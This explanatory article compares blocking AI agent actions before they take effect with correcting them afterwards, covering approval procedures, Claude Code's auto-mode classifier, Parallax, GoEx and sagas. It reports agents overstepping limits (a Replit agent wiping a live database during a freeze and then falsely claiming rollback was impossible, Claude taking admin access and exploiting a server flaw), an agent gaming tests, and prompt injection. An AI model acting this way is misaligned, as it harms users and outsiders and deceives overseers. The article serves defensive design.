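# Blocking autonomous AI actions before they take effect or correcting them afterwards

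## What it means to check an AI action before or after it takes effect

AI agents are programs built on language models that can do things like post on social media, edit and run code, send email and make purchases, as well as answer questions. The people who run them can control harmful actions in two ways. The first is a gate, which is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. A person, a fixed rule or a classifier (a model that sorts acceptable actions from unacceptable ones) can make this check. The second is after-the-fact correction, which means letting the agent act, then finding and repairing any bad actions. Most working systems do some of each, so the people running them usually have to choose which actions to hold back and which to let go ahead.

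### One payment on a timeline

Suppose an agent pays the bills of a small company. On Monday it reads an invoice from a fraudster posing as a supplier and prepares a transfer of $4,800 to the account listed. The action is only proposed at this point, because no money has moved. If the company has a gate, the check happens now. The action takes effect when the bank executes the transfer. On Thursday the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, and the company discovers the mistake. Anything the company then does to get the money back is correction.

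Each kind of intervention has a usual place on that line.

| Intervention | When it acts | What it would do here |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Before effect | The bookkeeper sees the payee and the amount, and accepts or refuses |
| Fixed rule | Before effect | Software refuses any transfer to an account the company has never paid |
| Automated classifier | Before effect | A model scores the transfer for signs of fraud and stops it above a threshold |
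| Holding period | Between the check and the effect | The transfer waits 24 hours, and anyone in the company can cancel it |
| Monitoring | After effect | Software compares the bank statement with the order book every night |
| Takedown | After someone notices | Nothing, since the agent published nothing |
| Rollback | After someone notices | The company restores Sunday's accounting records, but the money stays gone |
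| Compensating action | After someone notices | The bank claws back the sum, or an insurer pays it |

A holding period gives people time to find a mistake, but if no one looks during the 24 hours, the money leaves anyway. Monitoring doesn't repair harm, but it shortens the detection delay, which is the time between a harmful action taking effect and someone noticing it. In this example, the delay is three days.

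The last three rows are easy to confuse. Takedown means removing a post or other published item after people could see it. Rollback means returning a system to a saved earlier state. A compensating action is a new action that offsets one that can't be erased, as a refund offsets a payment.

### When an action takes effect, and who bears the harm

The payment takes effect when the bank executes it, and the company whose account the agent used bears the loss first. An email or a workplace message takes effect when someone else can read it. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that an agent exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Deleting such a message removes it from the channel, but colleagues who have read it still know the figures.

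A posting bot acts in front of a much larger audience. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. Users tag it with a question such as "is this real?", and it often replies in a public post of under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The reply takes effect when other users can see it. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted replies that praised Adolf Hitler and singled out people with Jewish surnames. Users and the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, complained, according to DW. X deleted some of the posts several hours later (ARY News, 2025, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*). The whole episode lasted 16 hours, according to Ticong (2025) in *Grok's Meltdown*.

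All of that was correction after the fact, and outsiders noticed much of what needed correcting. xAI then announced a check before posting as well. DW quotes the company as saying it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X."

A bot's public reply often harms people who neither used the bot nor ran it. The July posts attacked a whole group. Masnick and Bode of the blog Techdirt describe how, around the turn of 2026, Grok publicly produced images of real people, some of them children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down.

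A coding agent's delete command can do all its damage with nobody watching. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands in a developer's shell, the text interface to the operating system. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything inside it as soon as the shell runs it, without asking for confirmation. This harms the developer if the files were private work, and colleagues or customers if the files belonged to a shared system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an internal example on a shared system. In a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

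Claude Code also shows how several gates can apply in sequence, starting with fixed rules. A user can write rules that deny an action, make the software ask the user first, or allow the action outright. Anthropic says the software checks them in that order and applies the first match. The program around the model enforces these rules, so they hold whatever the model tries to do. Engineers at the robotics company Nuro deny recursive deletes outright in their settings, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

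If no rule settles an action, the mode determines how it is handled. In Manual mode, a person must approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests before they run. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, file reads and most edits inside the project folder go ahead, and a separate classifier model reviews nearly everything else before it runs. According to Anthropic, this classifier by default blocks a forced recursive delete if the target is a variable whose value it doesn't have access to, because it can't determine what the command would remove. The agent can try again with the full path written out. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to prompting the person for approval.

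The same product has a mode that lets file edits through without prompts, so the developer reviews and corrects them afterwards. The mode also lets `rm` run unprompted on ordinary paths inside the project folder. A rollback feature saves the state of the code before each of the user's prompts, but Anthropic warns that it covers only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, not changes made by shell commands. The agent can therefore delete a file through the shell without asking, and the rollback feature can't restore it. The developer would need another copy, such as one in a version-control system.

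### Measuring a gate and the correction behind it

Take 1,000 invented replies by a posting bot, 50 of them harmful, and a gate that sorts them like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate stops | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Gate lets through | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the gate stops, here 19 of 950, or 2%.

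The 2% false-block rate is the share of harmless replies that the gate blocks. The share of blocks that are mistakes is much higher, about a third in the table (19 of 59), and it depends on how common harmful actions are. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were harmful, a gate with the same two error rates would stop 8 of them along with about 20 harmless ones, so roughly 70% of its blocks would be mistakes. Users of an agent that rarely does harm may therefore find its gate mostly a hindrance, even when the gate is quite accurate. Setting a classifier's threshold more strictly lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate.

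The 10 harmful replies that got through are now a matter for correction. Their exposure is the number of people who see them, or whom they affect, before anyone corrects them. Suppose each reply gains 200 readers an hour, someone notices it after three hours, and removal takes one hour more. Each reply then reaches 800 readers and the ten together reach 8,000, counting a person once for each reply read. As a formula:

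exposure = harmful actions × miss rate × readers per hour × hours until removal

Without the gate, the miss rate is 100% and the exposure is 40,000. To get back down to 8,000 by correction alone, the operator would have to notice and remove every harmful reply within 48 minutes. For public posts, a better gate and a quicker takedown can partly substitute for each other. But real posts gain readers unevenly, and one that spreads fast in its first hour would need a much quicker removal than the formula gives.

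Detecting an action quickly is a poor substitute for blocking it when the harm does not grow with time. A delete command finishes within a second or so. Noticing it after one minute instead of one hour helps if a backup exists or if other work is about to depend on the missing files, but otherwise changes little.

### Where the distinction comes from

Moderators of online communities had to choose between preventing actions and correcting them afterwards long before the question arose for AI agents. In *The Virtues of Moderation*, the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2015) listed four things that moderators do: they exclude people, charge for access, organise content and shape a community's norms. They can do each of these by software or by hand, openly or secretly, centrally or through many separate moderators, and before the fact (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Moderators acting ex ante use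 their control of the infrastructure to allow some actions and prohibit others, while those acting ex post punish offenders and put right what has gone wrong, which Grimmelmann considers the more traditionally law-like technique. Grimmelmann notes that scholars have regularly rediscovered the distinction between the two.

The four choices are independent of one another, so either a human or software can check an AI agent's action before or after it takes effect. A human who reviews what an agent did yesterday is still "in the loop", though people often use the phrase as if it meant approval in advance. Grimmelmann's ex post moderation also includes punishment, and the threat of it gives human members a reason to behave if they value their standing in the community. A bot has no such standing to lose in any ordinary sense, so ex post checks on agents rely mainly on repair.

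Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) apply the distinction to publication in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, a study of a system that holds back edits on 17 Wikipedia editions. Under prepublication moderation, a contribution stays hidden from the general public until a moderator or an algorithm approves it. Under postpublication moderation, it appears instantly and stays up until someone changes or removes it. Tran and colleagues note that most systems that check beforehand also do some correcting afterwards.

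### Large platforms already do both

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) gives the fullest public description of how this works at scale. The British communications regulator based the report on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. In its simplified sequence, automated systems compare each upload with databases of known forbidden material, such as images of child sexual abuse, and block any matches before publication. Everything else goes public, typically within seconds. Classifiers or user reports then identify suspect items, and human moderators review them and remove those that break the rules. Users whose posts are removed can appeal and may get them restored.

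The matching step runs before publication, but it stops only copies or close copies of material someone has already identified. It would catch little of what a posting bot writes, because a language model composes new text for each reply. Classifiers check new material. Ofcom did not establish whether they usually run before or after publication, and argues that a difference of a few seconds should matter little or not at all to users. That is reasonable for a post, which few people will see in its first seconds, but not for a delete command, which can destroy data in that time.

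The delay is longer for items that await human review. Suspect posts may stay visible until a moderator reaches them, sometimes with reduced prominence so that fewer people see them. Who is protected depends on the order of review. Ofcom gives a hypothetical example of two posts, one that is probably very harmful and gets 100 views an hour, and another that may be mildly harmful and gets 10,000. Reviewing the first post first would protect a few people from serious harm, while starting with the second would protect many people from a slight, uncertain harm.

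Human review of everything before publication is rare. Ofcom gives the pornography site Pornhub and the children's app Lego Life as examples, and the regulator thinks the practice is likely to make sense only where the possible harm is severe and the volume of new material is low. A process designed to limit how many users see an item is also poorly suited to private messages, because they go to only one or a few people, who expect them quickly. An agent's email or payment resembles a private message in this respect, so experience with public posts is a weaker guide to checking it.

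## The case for checking before the action takes effect

People who favour gates begin their argument with actions like these, which do most of their harm as soon as they take effect. A bookkeeper who refuses the $4,800 transfer on Monday prevents the loss. By Thursday, the company can only ask the bank or an insurer to cover the loss, and either may refuse.

Leaked information is even harder to get back. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the company's model, Claude, tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The auto mode classifier denied the request. If the report had been published, Anthropic could have deleted the page but not any copies strangers had already made.

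Agents also act faster than people can follow. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agent software, describes a July 2025 case on the coding platform Replit. The user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze, but the agent ran a destructive migration (a scripted change to a database's structure) on the live database, deleting records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then falsely reported that rollback was impossible, but the user got the data back. The case is therefore weak evidence that such harm is irreversible, but it does show that nobody had time to intervene and that the agent's account of what could be repaired was unreliable.

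Checking first can also protect people who never agreed to bear the risk. A developer can accept the risk that an agent will wreck the developer's own files, but can't accept it on a stranger's behalf. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and says the real-world impact was minimal, but the sites' operators had no say in whether an agent should try these things. If the only control is correction, outsiders like these bear the harm first and may also have to discover it.

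People can correct a harmful action only after they notice it, and some harmful actions give no obvious sign that anything is wrong. When an employee at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier caught the mismatch. Without it, the billing access would have worked as expected, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to look further. A regular permissions audit could also have found the problem, but the excess access would have stayed open until then.

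### Parallax: an agent that can only propose

Fokou (2026) argues in *PARALLAX* that the system that reasons about actions should be unable to carry them out. Fokou mainly criticizes the common practice of writing safety rules into an agent's prompt. A language model processes those rules the same way as everything else it reads, so a sentence hidden in an invoice may override them. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone tries to divert an agent from its user's task by planting instructions in material it reads. Fokou argues that rules that exist only inside the model give no protection once an attack has taken it over.

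Fokou borrows the remedy from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH handles network traffic in a process with few privileges and controls logins in a separate one, so an attacker who takes over the first process doesn't gain the powers of the second. In OpenParallax, Fokou's demonstration program, the language model likewise runs in a process with no access to files or the shell, and no network access except to the model provider. It can only propose actions to a second process, the engine, which holds the tools and checks each proposal.

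The checks start with written rules, which settle the clearest cases. A set of 37 pattern rules and a small trained classifier then examine the rest, and either can block an action. A separate language model reviews uncertain cases, up to 100 a day by default, and sends those it can't settle to a person. The engine refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes, or if any check crashes or returns an error. Security engineers call this failing closed, and it means that a fault in the checks also stops legitimate work.

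Some harmful plans consist of harmless-looking steps. For example, an agent may read a file of passwords and later make a web request that contains them. The engine therefore labels sensitive data when the agent reads it and carries the label through later steps, so that it can block the request.

Fokou also allows for correction. Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file, it saves a copy that the user can restore. But the engine can't unsend an email or undo a call to another company's system, so Fokou recommends human approval for external actions that nobody can reverse.

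To test the design, Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and fed 280 harmful actions straight to the engine. With default settings, it blocked 277 of them and none of 50 harmless actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 harmless ones, a false-block rate of 36%. These results probably overstate how well the design works, because Fokou added rules after early testing exposed gaps, so the gate was partly tuned on its own test. The true false-block rate with default settings could also be several per cent, since 50 harmless actions are too few to rule that out.

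The design also has a gap that matters for coding agents, because the engine checks the command that runs a script but not what the script does. A compromised agent could write a harmful script in one step and run it in another.

When Fokou sent the attacks through three current models in the ordinary way, the models refused every one, with or without the engine's checks. Fokou treats the separation as a safeguard for when a model fails to refuse. Its value depends on how often that happens in practice, which this test can't measure.

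### What a sound human approval involves

Fokou's last check is a person's approval, but that approval is of little use if the software then does something else. The UT Austin lecture sets out a procedure to prevent this. It would work as follows for Monday's payment.

| Step | In the payment example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The agent drafts one exact transfer but can't send it | The bookkeeper approves a goal, "pay our suppliers", and the agent chooses payees and sums afterwards |
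| Show | The bookkeeper sees the amount, the account number and a note that the account is new | A request to "pay the supplier's invoice" looks routine |
| Bind | Software ties the approval to this draft alone | Someone changes the account number after the approval, and the money goes there |
| Recheck | Just before sending, software confirms that the invoice is still unpaid | The bookkeeper has paid it by hand in the meantime, and the company pays twice |
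| Execute | A separate program, which holds the bank credentials, sends the approved transfer | An agent with its own access to the account skips the approval |
| Record | Software stores the approver's name and the bank's reference, and compares them with the statement | The company has only the agent's report of what happened |

Software can bind an approval to a draft with a digest, a short code computed from the whole draft. If one digit of the account number changes, the digest changes too, and the software rejects the approval. In the lecture's example, the approval also expires after 15 minutes and contains a number that works only once, so nobody can reuse the approval for a second payment.

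The recheck can catch changes in the world that the digest misses because the draft has stayed the same. If the software finds a change, it should stop and prepare a new draft for approval, because nobody approved the action under the new circumstances.

Software can also reject bad drafts before they take up anyone's time. It can check that every field is present, that the payee exists and that the agent has permission to propose payments.

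The procedure must specify what happens when the reviewer is away. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends setting a time limit, then turning to a second reviewer, and typically refusing the action if nobody responds. If the software let the payment go ahead at the deadline, reviewers would have time to stop it, but their approval would not be required.

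On Replit, most of these steps were missing. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, the same credentials gave access to both the test and live databases, and no person saw the migration before it ran. A check outside the model could have stopped the command from running, however the agent interpreted the instruction.

### An automated gate: Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, software handles most of these approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes three tiers, and only the last uses the classifier.

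The first tier applies fixed rules. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends approvals that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one that covers every Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

The second tier lets the agent edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic allows this because developers can review the edits through version control, so this tier relies on correcting mistakes afterwards. According to *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's manual for the product, the classifier still reviews changes to sensitive files in the folder, such as the agent's own settings.

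Everything else goes to the third tier, where a classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs on only a few.

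Auto mode blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it. The second stage can therefore clear harmless actions that the first flagged, but it can't catch harmful ones that the first passed, so Anthropic tuned the first stage to be overcautious. The second stage greatly reduces the false-block rate but raises the miss rate.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a classifier that read this might accept it. The software also removes most of what the agent's tools return, because prompt injections come from web pages and files. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent if it looks like an attack.

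Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Fokou's reviewing model has a similar limitation because it receives a single action and no information about the task. All three attacks that got past OpenParallax's default settings were ambiguous actions that this model misjudged.

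Leaving out tool results also makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic has since relaxed the restriction in some cases. For instance, before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the software now shows the classifier whether any unsaved work exists.

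The classifier's instructions are to judge what an action would do, however the command is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to assess the script's contents, which addresses the gap in Fokou's design. The classifier then compares the action with written rules, which Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sorts into hard and soft blocks. Hard blocks apply whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers sending private data outside. Soft blocks cover actions such as releasing software to customers, and a listed exception or an explicit request from the user can lift them.

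The request must describe the specific action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it, and the classifier then blocks actions that would break those limits. But in a long session the software may condense the conversation and lose the message, so Anthropic advises users to write a fixed rule if they need a guarantee. The Replit user had given only a conversational instruction, with no classifier to enforce it.

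When an agent delegates part of its work to another agent, the classifier checks the assignment first. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's messages would normally appear, so without this check, a task that no human requested would look authorised. The classifier then reviews the second agent's actions as they come, and reviews the whole record again at the end.

After an action is blocked, the session continues. The agent receives the refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In the March design it also received the reason, but in most sessions it now gets only the words "Blocked by classifier", which give it less information. The user can open a list of recent denials and let the agent retry one. If the classifier fails and returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

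Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks guards against an agent that keeps trying to get the same result. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but not the total for the session. The March design shut down unattended sessions at the limit because there was no one to ask for approval. According to the Anthropic manual, the software now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false blocks, but a person no longer has to look at the session when it reaches the limit.

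### One request through the pipeline

A case from the incident log at Anthropic shows how the parts fit together. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and it may exist on the developer's own machine, on a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic gives this as an example of what auto mode should stop. Under the current rules, the request would go roughly like this:

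1. The agent lists the branches. This changes nothing, so the first tier lets it through.
2. The agent proposes a command beginning `git push origin --delete`, followed by the names of the branches. It isn't a file edit, so the second tier doesn't apply, and the command goes to the classifier.
3. The first stage, which is set to block when in doubt, should flag a bulk deletion on a shared server.
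4. The second stage consults the rule on destructive Git commands. Ordinary pushes to the project's own server pass by default, but deleting branches there is a soft block, and the user must have named both the operation and its target. "Clean up old branches" doesn't mention deletion, the server or any particular branch.
5. The software refuses the command. The agent could now list the branches it found and ask which ones to remove.
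6. The user replies, "Delete `login-test` and `old-menu` from the server." This names the operation and the targets, so the same kind of command can pass for those two branches.

A bare "yes" at the last step might not be enough, because if the agent had asked its question in an ordinary message, the classifier wouldn't have received the list the user was agreeing to.

The result also depends on the user's settings. Auto mode keeps narrow advance approvals in force, and Anthropic warns that one of these can let a destructive variant of a command through without review. If a user had approved every command beginning with `git push`, the branches might be deleted without the classifier checking the command. If the user had instead written a rule to ask before every push, they would get a prompt.

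### A gate is only as good as its reviewer

The main objection to gates is that they stop only what the reviewer recognises as harmful. The approval procedure ensures that the company sends exactly the payment the bookkeeper approved, but if the bookkeeper approves a fraudulent $4,800 payment without reading it, the company will still send the money. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many routine requests, makes this likely. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but in a controlled test people also approved most of the dangerous commands researchers showed them.

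Defenders of gates reply that reviewers can do better with fewer, clearer decisions. AWS advises against sending every action to a person, because that produces rubber-stamping. Its baseline lets an agent read freely and reserves the strictest approval for actions such as deletions and financial transactions. It also says that fixed rules should ultimately determine which requests are risky. A language model that read the same untrusted material as the agent might be misled by the same trick and mark a dangerous request as safe.

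Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they would catch more harm, because people also reject plans for being clumsy or missing the point.

Advocates of gates disagree about what the reviewer should see. AWS wants people to see the agent's reasoning as well as the proposed action, because the action alone may mean little to them. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier because they may be persuasive but wrong, and they could mislead people in the same way. A sensible compromise would be to show the real account number and amount first, and present the agent's reasons separately, as claims to check.

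The other reply is to replace the human reviewer with a classifier, which doesn't get tired. In the same controlled test, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. But the classifier makes a different kind of mistake. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that justified the other errors it caused.

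If the user in that case had read the prompt, they would have known immediately that their request didn't cover a force push. So which reviewer is better for a given action depends on whether the user is likely to read the prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic aimed auto mode mainly at people who would otherwise turn the prompts off. The company has since made auto mode the usual starting mode, but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

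## The case for letting the agent act and correcting it afterwards

Claude Code's auto mode already leaves most edits to project files for developers to review afterwards. Supporters of after-the-fact correction would extend this to much more of an agent's work, with a person reviewing the result once the task is finished.

### Judging results instead of proposals

A programmer may struggle to predict what a long database command will do, but can often see at a glance that the resulting table is wrong. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) base their argument on this difference. They compare it to baking, where tasting the cake is probably a better check than reading the recipe. They concede that for an audit report, it may be better to check how the auditors worked.

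People also find it hard to write down in advance everything they want, so a gate often enforces an incomplete list. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes an agent told to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent raised the store's throughput sixfold, and its version passed every correctness test. But nobody had written down that the store must keep the values users save, and the new version no longer did. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated each value when a test requested it.

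Krentsel and colleagues argue that no one can certify a check before release as complete, because people's intentions and the conditions of use keep changing. People often discover what they want only when they see software do something else. For example, a company may realise that large refunds need approval only after its agent has issued a four-figure one.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI models are better at fixing an agent's mistakes afterwards than during the task. It used 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and sent emails. In one condition, the reviewing model saw the whole run, knew that it had failed, and could replace any one action. In the other, it watched the run without knowing how it would end, and could replace one irreversible action before it took effect. The researchers then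 restored the simulation to the point just before the chosen action, made the replacement and let the agent carry on.

Four models reviewed agents' runs both live and afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the agents' success rate by 45 percentage points when it reviewed afterwards and by 31 when it reviewed live, compared with replaying the agent's own action. When reviewing live, it stepped in on every failing run, but in 40% of them it did so before the step it blamed in its later review. It usually made the agent read something, and the agent could then still make the same mistake. The other three models showed no detectable difference between live and later review.

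This is limited support for judging results. The reviewers were models, and people may judge differently. In the later review, they were also told at the start that the run had failed, which in practice someone has to find out.

### The cost of checking harmless actions

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so someone who reviews them all spends most of that time on actions that needed no review. Leaving aside delays and false blocks, a review pays for itself only if

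cost of one review < share of harmful actions × (1 − miss rate) × average loss from a harmful action

The loss from a harmful action is the harm that remains after any correction, plus the cost of correcting it. Suppose that 1 action in 200 is harmful, that the reviewer misses a fifth of the harmful ones, and that each review takes 30 seconds of a bookkeeper's time, worth 50 cents. Reviewing is worth the cost only if the average loss per harmful action is more than $125. The loss from a misfiled document that takes a minute to move back is far smaller than that, and the loss from the fraudulent $4,800 transfer is far larger. Delays and false blocks raise the threshold. But harm that nobody notices counts in full, because nobody corrects it.

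*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that too much oversight can cause approval fatigue and also reduces the benefit of delegating work to an agent.

Correction can also deal with errors that nobody foresaw and no gate would detect. A backup lets a company restore its data whether the damage came from a prompt injection, a clumsy command or a fault in the gate. For this reason, even Fokou, who argues for gates, includes rollback in OpenParallax to remedy new kinds of attack and ambiguous actions that pass every check.

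### GoEx: undo and damage confinement

Patil and colleagues put their argument into practice with GoEx, a program that carries out the actions a language model proposes. It dates from 2024, when agents were much less capable, and is best read as an early design. The paper explains how the program works but reports no tests of how often its undo feature succeeds.

In "post-facto validation", a person judges an action by its output after the system has carried it out. Because nobody approves the action in advance, the system needs another safeguard. It offers an undo where possible. For actions that can't be undone, it relies on damage confinement, which means limiting in advance how much harm the agent could do.

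Deleting an email shows how undo can work on a service that the program doesn't control. GoEx can't return a Gmail mailbox to an earlier state as it could with a database of its own. Patil and colleagues suggest that it save a copy of each email before deleting it. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old newsletters, and it also deletes a message from the user's landlord:

1. The agent selects 41 messages to delete, including the landlord's.
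2. The program saves copies of all 41 and then deletes them from the mailbox, without asking anyone.
3. The user looks through the deletions and sees the landlord's name.
4. The user chooses undo, and the program puts that message back from the copy.

Undo works only if the program copies the message before deleting it. The copies take up storage and are one more place from which private mail could leak. Undo also can't recover lost time. If the landlord wanted an answer by Friday and the user doesn't check the deletions until Monday, the user can restore the message but has already missed the deadline.

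Users can't recall an email once a short time has passed, so GoEx relies on damage confinement instead. A user might allow the agent to read email but not to send it. Patil and colleagues suggest that people will set such limits according to how much risk they can tolerate. Someone might accept a pizza going to the wrong address but not want an agent to have access to their bank account. GoEx enforces the limits crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only that service's credentials. A request to send a Slack message gives the agent access to Slack but not to the bank, though the agent could still send the wrong message. Withholding credentials is a fixed rule applied before the agent acts, so GoEx itself relies on blocking actions in advance when it can't undo them.

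To reverse an action, the program first looks in a table that lists known undos for each action. If it finds none, it prompts the language model to write one. This can go wrong in small ways. For example, "delete Slack messages" reverses "send a Slack message" only if the program deletes the right number of them. The program records whether each undo worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once" about any action, but that one failure could still destroy the only copy of something. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

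For databases, the user chooses between two ways to undo a command. With reversal, the model writes a second command to cancel the first, and the program tests the pair on a small mock database that the model also writes. With versioning, the program runs the command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes permanent all together or not at all. It holds the transaction open until the user accepts the changes or rolls them back. Versioning guarantees the undo, but it is slower and can keep other users waiting. It is also partly a form of blocking, since the user sees a real result but still decides before it becomes final.

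Later designers have put less trust in undo commands that a model writes. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) credit GoEx with providing undo and damage confinement, but they require proof that each recovery works. Of 478 useful changes that a model made to agent software, 197 failed their test. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system closer to versioning. The system makes local changes in a separate copy and holds back outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. Ion Stoica, who helped design GoEx, co-wrote *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, which advises people to detect misbehaviour, limit its impact and then revise the requirements that allowed it.

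### Sagas: a compensating action for each step

When a task fails halfway through, some of its steps are done and others are not. A database can avoid this by holding all the steps in one transaction, but a long transaction ties up resources and delays other users' shorter ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each smaller transaction takes effect immediately, so other people's work can run in between, and each has a compensating transaction to undo its effects. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part already done.

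The steps are T₁ to Tₙ, and their compensations are C₁, C₂ and so on. If nothing goes wrong, the system runs T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. If the step after Tₖ fails, the system runs Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁, in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent is booking a trip and finds that there are no rental cars left:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Book a flight for $420 | Succeeds |
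| T₂ | Reserve a hotel room with a $60 deposit | Succeeds |
| T₃ | Rent a car | Fails, so there is nothing to compensate |
| C₂ | Cancel the hotel room | Succeeds, but the hotel keeps the deposit |
| C₁ | Cancel the flight | Succeeds, and the airline refunds $420 |

The traveller now has no half-finished trip to sort out, but has lost $60. While the bookings stood, the airline may also have turned away someone who wanted that seat. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) also uses the example of a lost deposit, and argues that when a step is irreversible, the system should let the user decide what to do instead of rolling back. Here, the agent could have stopped when the car rental failed and asked whether the traveller would rather keep the room and take taxis. It could also have tried to rent the car first and paid the deposit last.

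Developers have since adapted sagas to language-model agents. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that keeps each step's inputs and outputs so it can later work out what to compensate. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises that system for relying on a language model to choose the compensating action.

A saga starts compensating when a step fails, and software can often detect the failure from an error message. But if the agent books the flight, room and car in the wrong city, every step succeeds, so nothing triggers the cancellations until a person notices.

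### The argument from free speech

The regulation of human speech also provides a legal and moral argument for correcting bots' public posts afterwards. Chiao and Harel (2023) introduce it in *Content Moderation Online* by imagining a button that makes someone who is about to commit an assault lose interest in it. Pressing it would spare the victim injury and the attacker punishment, so it is hard to see why you wouldn't. But if the button prevented every assault, it would also prevent comforting hugs and pats on the back, because Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent. If people act first, the authorities can overlook the harmless cases.

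Chiao and Harel give four considerations for choosing between prevention and punishment after the fact:

| Consideration | Favours prevention | Favours acting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | A precise rule can pick out the harmful cases | Only a vague standard will do, because so much depends on context |
| Cost of errors | Letting harmful speech through is much worse | Blocking innocent speech is much worse |
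| Transparency | The facts are clear and public debate would add little | The public has reason to see and argue about individual cases |
| Adaptation of norms | The norm is settled, as with child sexual abuse images | The norm is still changing, as with the line between abrasive and intimidating posts |

Societies sometimes improve a rule because someone has broken it in public, as Rosa Parks did by refusing to give up her seat. If prevention had been perfect, she could not have refused, and people would have had no refusal to argue about.

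Chiao and Harel still favour prevention for narrowly defined, high-stakes speech where norms are stable and widely shared. They also accept that platforms carry far too many posts for anyone to judge each dispute afterwards.

Their abstract classes content moderation as ex ante because it stops speech from reaching an audience. In the body of the article, they say it can be ex ante or ex post. They count a takedown, the removal of a post after complaints, as ex post, though a fast enough takedown comes close to prevention.

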